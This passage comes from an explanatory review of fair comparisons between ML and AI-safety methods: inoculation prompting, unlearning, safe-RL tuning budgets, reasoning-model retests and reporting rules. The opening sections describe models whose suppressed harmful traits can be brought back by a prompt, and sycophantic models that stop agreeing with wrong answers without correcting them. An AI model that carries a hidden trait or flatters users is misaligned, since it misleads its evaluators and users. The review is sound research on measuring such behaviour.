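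Unrelated prompts, such as a fact about bismuth, also suppressed traits in some experiments, but in another experiment they made the traits spread more widely. Riché and Warncke conclude that the mismatch between training and test prompts explains part of the benefit in at least some cases, but they could not determine how much. They used one seed per result and fairly weak models.

If inoculation only slowed learning, more training data should shrink its effect. In the one experiment where Riché and Warncke found a clear trend, the suppression from mismatched prompts grew with the amount of data. This is consistent with the model learning the trait fully but linking it to the prompt. A more direct test would compare an inoculated model with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary run that has the same level of the wanted skill. If the bad trait were equally common in both, inoculation would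 have done no more than early stopping.

Evidence also suggests an effect beyond mismatched prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than instructions to misbehave. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut broadly harmful behavior from about 7 percent of answers to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models and outperformed placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the instruction was also used at test time, which a mismatch between prompts cannot explain.

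Even so, the trait is still there. Tan and colleagues (2025), in the other original paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, easily brought it back by telling the model that it was evil. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the trait more strongly the closer it brings the model's internal state to its state during inoculated training. The technique therefore makes the trait appear less often by default, and a test that uses only ordinary prompts will overstate how much of the trait has been removed.

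A lower rate of bad behavior may not mean that good behavior has replaced it. For example, a sycophantic model may learn to agree less often with users' wrong answers but still not correct them, as a useful model would. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely gave a genuine correction, though they could look fixed if measured only by how often they agreed with the user.

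### Objections to matching on usefulness

When researchers match methods on usefulness, how they measure it can favor one method. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that methods such as NPO retained about as much ability on multiple-choice questions as methods that alter internal representations, but much less on questions that required a written answer. Researchers who matched the two groups on multiple-choice scores would miss this damage.

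Matching methods on usefulness can also hide a method's weakness. Suppose method C from the opening example cannot exceed a usefulness of 70. A comparison at 70 would show that it is the safest choice, but not that a developer who needs 80 cannot use it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, gradient ascent scored a respectable 0.78 on other knowledge after blending, although the method alone had left the model with none of that knowledge. The study also reports the scores from before blending.

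A trade-off curve can leave out practical requirements. Postprocessing for fairness requires a decision-maker to know each person's group and apply different thresholds, which may be impossible or unlawful even if the resulting accuracy is good. The curve also omits training time. In the opening example, A and B are equal at every level of usefulness, but A takes twice as long to train. Comparing methods at equal usefulness also doesn't make durability tests comparable, because how durable a safeguard appears depends partly on how long testers train the model against it.

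## Rules proposed for running and reporting comparisons

Researchers have proposed two kinds of rule to make comparisons fairer. Disclosure rules require a team to report how it trained, tuned and stopped each method, while protocol rules require it to treat the methods equally. A team that tries 50 configurations of its own method and only one of the baseline can satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing both numbers, but it breaks any protocol rule that requires equal tuning.

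Disclosure takes almost no effort, because the team already has the information. However, readers who learn about the 50 configurations still don't know what the baseline would have scored after the same search. A protocol can require that search for the baseline too, but this means extra runs, and readers can't tell whether a team followed the protocol unless it also discloses what it did.

### Disclosure rules

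The NeurIPS conference introduced a paper checklist in 2021, and authors now answer 16 questions on matters such as experimental setups, theoretical claims and limitations. The first question in its *PaperChecklist* (2026) is whether a paper's main claims match its results, including how far the results can be expected to generalize. A team that tested a safety method at one training length and one cost limit should therefore not claim in the abstract that the method is safer in general.

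Full answers about the experimental setup can reveal any of the three inequalities, but they don't correct them. An author can describe a setup completely and accurately even if the baseline had half as much training as the method it was compared with.

For reinforcement learning, Eimer and colleagues ask researchers to report the search space, the search program and its settings, the measure used to pick a configuration, the seeds used for tuning and testing, and the final hyperparameters. They also ask teams that reuse published settings to state where the settings came from and how their developers tuned them. With this information, readers could spot most cases of unequal tuning. The recommendations don't cover which checkpoint to report, so a team could follow them and still use different stopping rules for its own method and the baseline.

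The list of details to report should include the search program used to tune each method, because it can distort the estimate of a method's performance. *Reproducibility Requires Consolidated Artifacts* (Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti, 2023) used a public collection of 39,419 training results to show that TPE, a program that concentrates on promising configurations, greatly overestimated the performance of one family of image classifiers, while random search gave a close estimate. If a team tunes its own method with TPE and the baseline with random search, its method may look better even if both searches try the same number of configurations.

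Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting expected score against tuning budget, which lets readers compare two methods at any budget that both searches reached. These curves show unequal tuning but not unequal training or stopping. If every run of the baseline was too short, its whole curve is too low, but nothing about it looks unusual.

### Equal tuning and selection for safety

Eimer and colleagues also propose that researchers give the new method and its baselines the same tuning budget and search space, and test them all on seeds not used for tuning. If the budget is in hours, the hardware should be comparable. If nobody knows how a baseline's published settings were chosen, researchers should preferably retune it. The rule about search spaces works for hyperparameters that the methods share but does not cover the others.

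Bista sets a more flexible standard, under which every algorithm gets a "comparable opportunity to perform well". Hyperparameters can differ, but researchers must tune a strong baseline with at least as much care and compute as the new method. Bista also asks researchers to report environment steps, training time and how often an algorithm reuses old data, because the number of model updates does not show how much experience the model had. These rules cover tuning budgets and most of the training budget, but they leave researchers to decide what counts as comparable.

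Bista adds a requirement for safe RL, which is to choose configurations by safety as well as reward. One suggested score is

score = R − a × max(0, C − d) − b × V − c × L

Here R is the average reward on validation scenarios, C is the average cost, d is the cost limit, V is the violation rate and L is the time the agent takes to choose an action. The weights a, b and c determine how much each problem counts.

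Suppose the limit is 25 and only the first two terms matter. One configuration earns a reward of 60 at a cost of 28, which exceeds the limit, and another earns 50 at a cost of 24. With a = 10, the value in Bista's sample program, the first scores 60 − 30 = 30 and the second scores 50, so the team picks the second. With a = 2, the first scores 54, so the team picks the first, even though it is unsafe. A team could influence the result by adjusting the weight after seeing the scores, or by using the formula for its own method while choosing the baseline's configuration by reward alone. To prevent this, the team has to fix the weights in advance and apply them to every method.

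A strict cutoff avoids having to choose weights. Tomilin and colleagues credit a method with a win on a task only if it has the highest reward among methods with a cost below 25, and Ray and colleagues use a similar cutoff. But an agent with a cost of 25.1 then loses to one with a cost of 24.9 that earns almost no reward. Bista's score, with a = 10, would deduct only one point from the first agent.

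Erratic training curves can also distort the choice of checkpoint. When researchers measure how long a safety-critical system takes to reach a target, Bista recommends counting the target as reached only when the system stays above it, and below the limit on violations, for several evaluations in a row. The same requirement would reduce the advantage that erratic methods gain when researchers report the best checkpoint.

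The organizers of the AlgoPerf competition apply the protocol themselves. They give every entrant the same tuning budget and replace the stopping rule with a set target, scoring entrants on the time taken to reach it. They can't equalize the tuning that developers did before entering. A safety version of the competition would need targets for both usefulness and safety, because with a usefulness target alone, a method could score well by reaching it unsafely.

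### Equal numbers of attempts at test time

In comparisons of language models, the number of attempts a model gets at each test problem is another budget. If a model solves a problem on 30 percent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. A team that gives five attempts to its own model and one attempt to an identical baseline would report a gain of 53 percentage points on that problem.

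Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that researchers often give models trained to reason more attempts than the baseline they are compared with. Developers train these models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Tu and colleagues propose that researchers give both models the same number of attempts with the same settings, and plot accuracy against the number of attempts, using at least three random seeds.

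Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues had already retested many such models under standard conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). The table shows results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Developers made the last three models by training the first with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Published score | Retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Retest by Tu and colleagues |
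|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | – | 28.7% | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The developers of Open-RS3 and its sister models had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks. In the retest, Open-RS3 leads its starting model by only 1 point, which chance could easily explain. DeepScaleR still leads by 8 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found it to be the only model trained from this baseline with robust, significant gains across benchmarks. Scores from the two retests differ by no more than about 3 points, much less than either set differs from the published scores.

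Unequal numbers of attempts explain only part of the change. Tu and colleagues caution that the published scores also came from different prompts, settings and ways of averaging. Of the 14 published scores in their main comparison, eight were higher than in the retest and six were lower.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured some of the other causes of score differences. One more correct answer on AIME raises the score by 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters shifted it by up to 8 points.

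In the retests, Hochlehnert and colleagues still found consistent, significant gains in reasoning when developers had applied reinforcement learning to Qwen models with no earlier training on worked solutions. One small model's accuracy on a set of 500 math problems rose from 51.7 to 73.5 percent.

Tu and colleagues want both models to use the same temperature, while Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model and keeping it fixed across tasks. A shared temperature is easier to check but may suit one model better than the other, just as a shared clip setting favored some safe RL methods. Choosing a temperature for each model is fairer if both searches are equally thorough and use problems from outside the test.

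Neither rule reveals unequal training or tuning. The retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues used ten seeds to generate ten sets of answers from one trained model. If a developer had trained 30 models and released the best, the retest would measure that model accurately without showing how much of its score came from choosing the best of 30.

Equal attempts matter for safety tests too. If an attack succeeds on 2 percent of tries, an attacker has an 18 percent chance of at least one success in 10 independent tries and an 87 percent chance in 100. A new defense tested with 10 tries per request would look far stronger than an identical baseline tested with 100.

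Tu and colleagues also ask researchers to report how often each model declines to answer, and to compare accuracy on the questions both models attempted. In one test, a Qwen chat model with 14 billion parameters left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained on worked reasoning left 102. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was 12.5 percent for the chat model and 10.5 percent for the reasoning model. The reasoning model could still get a higher total score by guessing more often, but the extra correct answers aren't worth the extra wrong ones if wrong answers are dangerous.

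### Experiments registered in advance

Researchers can also commit to a plan before they see any results. Yu (2026) did this in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a study of agents that learn from judgments of which attempt went better rather than from a numerical reward. Before running the experiments behind each main claim, Yu wrote down the statistical test, the rule for drawing a conclusion and the expected result. Yu also used separate seeds for tuning and testing, and calculated every method's final score as its average over the last tenth of training.

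The plan prevented at least one false claim. An early sweep with three seeds suggested that Yu's method was less sensitive to hyperparameters than the alternatives. The registered test used ten seeds and measured how much of its best performance each method kept under its worst settings. On a simulated moon landing, Yu's method kept 89 percent and PPO kept 54 percent. On Acrobot, the task of swinging up a jointed arm, PPO kept 92 percent and Yu's method kept 74 percent, so Yu dropped the claim.

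The paper also lists predictions that turned out wrong. In one experiment, a language model judged the landings, and the agent was supposed to land on the left half of the pad. Yu predicted that at least 85 percent of attempts would end in a landing, but only 27 percent did. Yu had decided to run more than five seeds only if the landing rate reached 80 percent, so Yu stopped at five and reported the failure. Without such a rule, a researcher could keep adding seeds until the average looked better.

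Registration makes it harder to change the stopping rule, the number of seeds or the measure of success after seeing the results, but it does not help if the plan itself treats the methods unequally. In Yu's main experiments, all methods used the same learning rate and number of passes over each batch of data. A later test of nine combinations of these settings on the moon-landing task shows how well the shared choice suited each method. The figures are returns averaged over all of training.

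| Method | Shared settings | Best of nine settings |
|---|---|---|
| Yu's method | 155 | 155 |
| PPO | 114 | 149 |

The shared settings were as good as any for Yu's method but much worse than the best settings for PPO. Yu reported that the new method was significantly better than PPO on this task after 3 million steps, with a final return of 262 against 235. Better settings might have raised PPO's final return less than its average over training, so the table does not show that Yu's result is wrong. But some of the 27-point lead may come from the settings, and the registered plan did not include a separately tuned PPO.

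### Compliance and enforcement

There is little direct evidence on whether checklists have changed how researchers treat baselines. The audit of 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published five years after NeurIPS introduced its checklist, found signs of repeated training runs in only 10. The audit was not limited to NeurIPS papers, so it is a weak test of the checklist.

Fostiropoulos and colleagues provide some evidence that disclosure is useful. They reviewed 142 attempts to replicate machine learning studies, all published in a replication journal. Of these, 115 succeeded, 13 partly succeeded and 14 failed. Hyperparameter details were missing about 20 percent more often in the studies that failed to replicate than in those that succeeded. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance, or to careless teams that both omit details and make mistakes. A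 successful replication also does not show that a comparison was fair, because an undertrained baseline will do badly again if someone repeats the same short run.

A stated rule also has little value if nothing enforces it. Orcetra, the program Zhang and Zhao tested, overran its time limit because it checked the clock before training each new model but never interrupted one already running. The table compares Orcetra with its two competitors, FLAML and AutoGluon.

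| Program | Stated limit | Median time used | Longest time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 1,351 seconds |
| FLAML | 60 seconds | 70 seconds | 689 seconds |
| AutoGluon | 60 seconds | 62 seconds | – |

Reporting only the stated time limits would have made the three budgets look equal. Zhang and Zhao note that reporting the time actually used is enough to show that the budgets were unequal. To fix this, they ran each Orcetra search in a separate process, which another process shut down if it ran past the limit and a short grace period. They also gave every program the same number of processor cores.

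Zhang and Zhao found another problem with the time limits while checking their files. After they added a feature to Orcetra and reran 131 of the datasets, its wins rose from 70 to 91. However, Orcetra never selected the new feature on these datasets, and its scores were identical on 117 of them. The machine had been busier during the rerun, so the two competitors got less done before their time ran out, while Orcetra took longer. Zhang and Zhao conclude that results from different runs are comparable only if researchers measure every program again together.

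### Cost, extra hyperparameters and unfamiliar baselines

Small groups may be unable to afford equal treatment of every method. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their standard makes testing more costly, but consider this necessary when people use the results to justify deploying a system. A small group can also treat methods equally without adding runs. With a budget of 24 runs, it can give 12 to each method instead of 20 to its own and 4 to the baseline. Its own method may then score lower, but the comparison will be more informative.

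Small budgets can be enough for some purposes. In experiments by Eimer and colleagues, the search program DEHB used the equivalent of ten full training runs and roughly matched or beat the best result from sweeps of 125 runs, at least on the seeds used for tuning. *AutoML Benchmark with shorter time constraints and early stopping* (Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers, 2025) tested 11 programs on 104 tasks with time limits shorter than the usual one and four hours. The programs' ranking stayed fairly consistent, although early stopping made their performance more varied.

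That result comes from programs that fit models to tables of data, and it may not hold for safety methods. In safe RL and preference optimization, rankings have changed with the length of training and the amount of tuning. A small group can still publish a comparison that gives each method the same small budget, as long as it limits its claim to that budget.

Another objection is that trying the same number of configurations for every method puts those with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage. Eimer and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving three search programs the same small budget but search spaces of different sizes. The table shows average penalties on the tuning seeds, so lower is better. The larger space had 11 hyperparameters for Acrobot and 7 for Pendulum, a balancing task.

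| Search program | Acrobot, learning rate only | Acrobot, all | Pendulum, learning rate only | Pendulum, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 71 | 71 | 71 | 112 |
| Random search | 78 | 83 | 89 | 144 |
| PB2 | 94 | 305 | 207 | 78 |

On Acrobot, DEHB and random search did almost as well when tuning 11 hyperparameters as when tuning one. On Pendulum, both did worse with the larger search space, while PB2 did much better. Extra hyperparameters therefore sometimes handicap a method, by an amount that depends on the task and the search program. Part of that handicap is fair, because anyone who uses the method will face the same search. The method's developers can reduce it by publishing a good default range for each hyperparameter, and researchers can report results at several tuning budgets to show whether the larger search space eventually leads to better results.

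A baseline's developers often know how to get better results from it than anyone else does, and this is the hardest problem to solve with a general rule. TRADES regained a lead over standard adversarial training only after another group reconsidered its weight decay, and CPO's results differ greatly between software libraries. Researchers could ask the developers for their preferred settings, but those may not suit the new task. Eimer and colleagues warn that recommended hyperparameters typically do not transfer well to other environments.

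A practical approach is to include the developers' configuration as a candidate in the baseline's search. Adding this one configuration lets the baseline benefit from its developers' knowledge, and the search can still find a better one. It doesn't capture expertise that nobody has written down, such as how to recognize a failing run early. Competitions in which developers enter their own methods use that expertise more directly, but few exist for safety methods.

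### A sample reporting table

The table below reports an invented comparison in safe RL. A team compares its own safety filter, which blocks dangerous actions, with PPO-Lagrangian on a navigation task with a cost limit of 25. A chip-hour, used in the last row, is one hour of computing on one chip.

| | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 10 million | 10 million |
| Pretraining | 2 million steps, once | None |
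| Runs during development | 20 | None by this team |
| Configurations in the search | 12, drawn at random | 12, drawn at random |
| Search space | Learning rate 0.0001–0.001; clip 0.1–0.3; filter margin 0–5 | Learning rate 0.0001–0.001; clip 0.1–0.3; step size for λ 0.001–0.1 |
| Stopping rule | Last checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
| Selection metric | Highest validation reward with a cost of at most 25 | Highest validation reward with a cost of at most 25 |
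| Seeds | 3 for tuning, 10 new ones for results | 3 for tuning, 10 new ones for results |
| Total compute, as measured | 199 chip-hours | 92 chip-hours |

The methods have equal main runs and search sizes, and they share a stopping rule and selection metric. If the team left pretraining, development and total compute out of its report, the comparison would look perfectly matched.

The last row shows that it isn't. Each run takes 3 chip-hours with the filter and 2 with PPO-Lagrangian. The search and the final runs come to 12 × 3 + 10 = 46 runs per method, which take 138 chip-hours for the filter and 92 for PPO-Lagrangian. The filter's development runs add 60 chip-hours and its pretraining adds 1.

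Testing one more PPO-Lagrangian configuration on three seeds would take 6 chip-hours, so the difference of 107 chip-hours is enough for 17 more configurations. Whether the team should run them depends on what it wants to claim. The table is sufficient to claim that the filter is better after equally large searches. To claim that the filter is the better use of a fixed amount of computing, the team would have to give PPO-Lagrangian the other 107 chip-hours or count only the filter results it could have obtained with 92 chip-hours.
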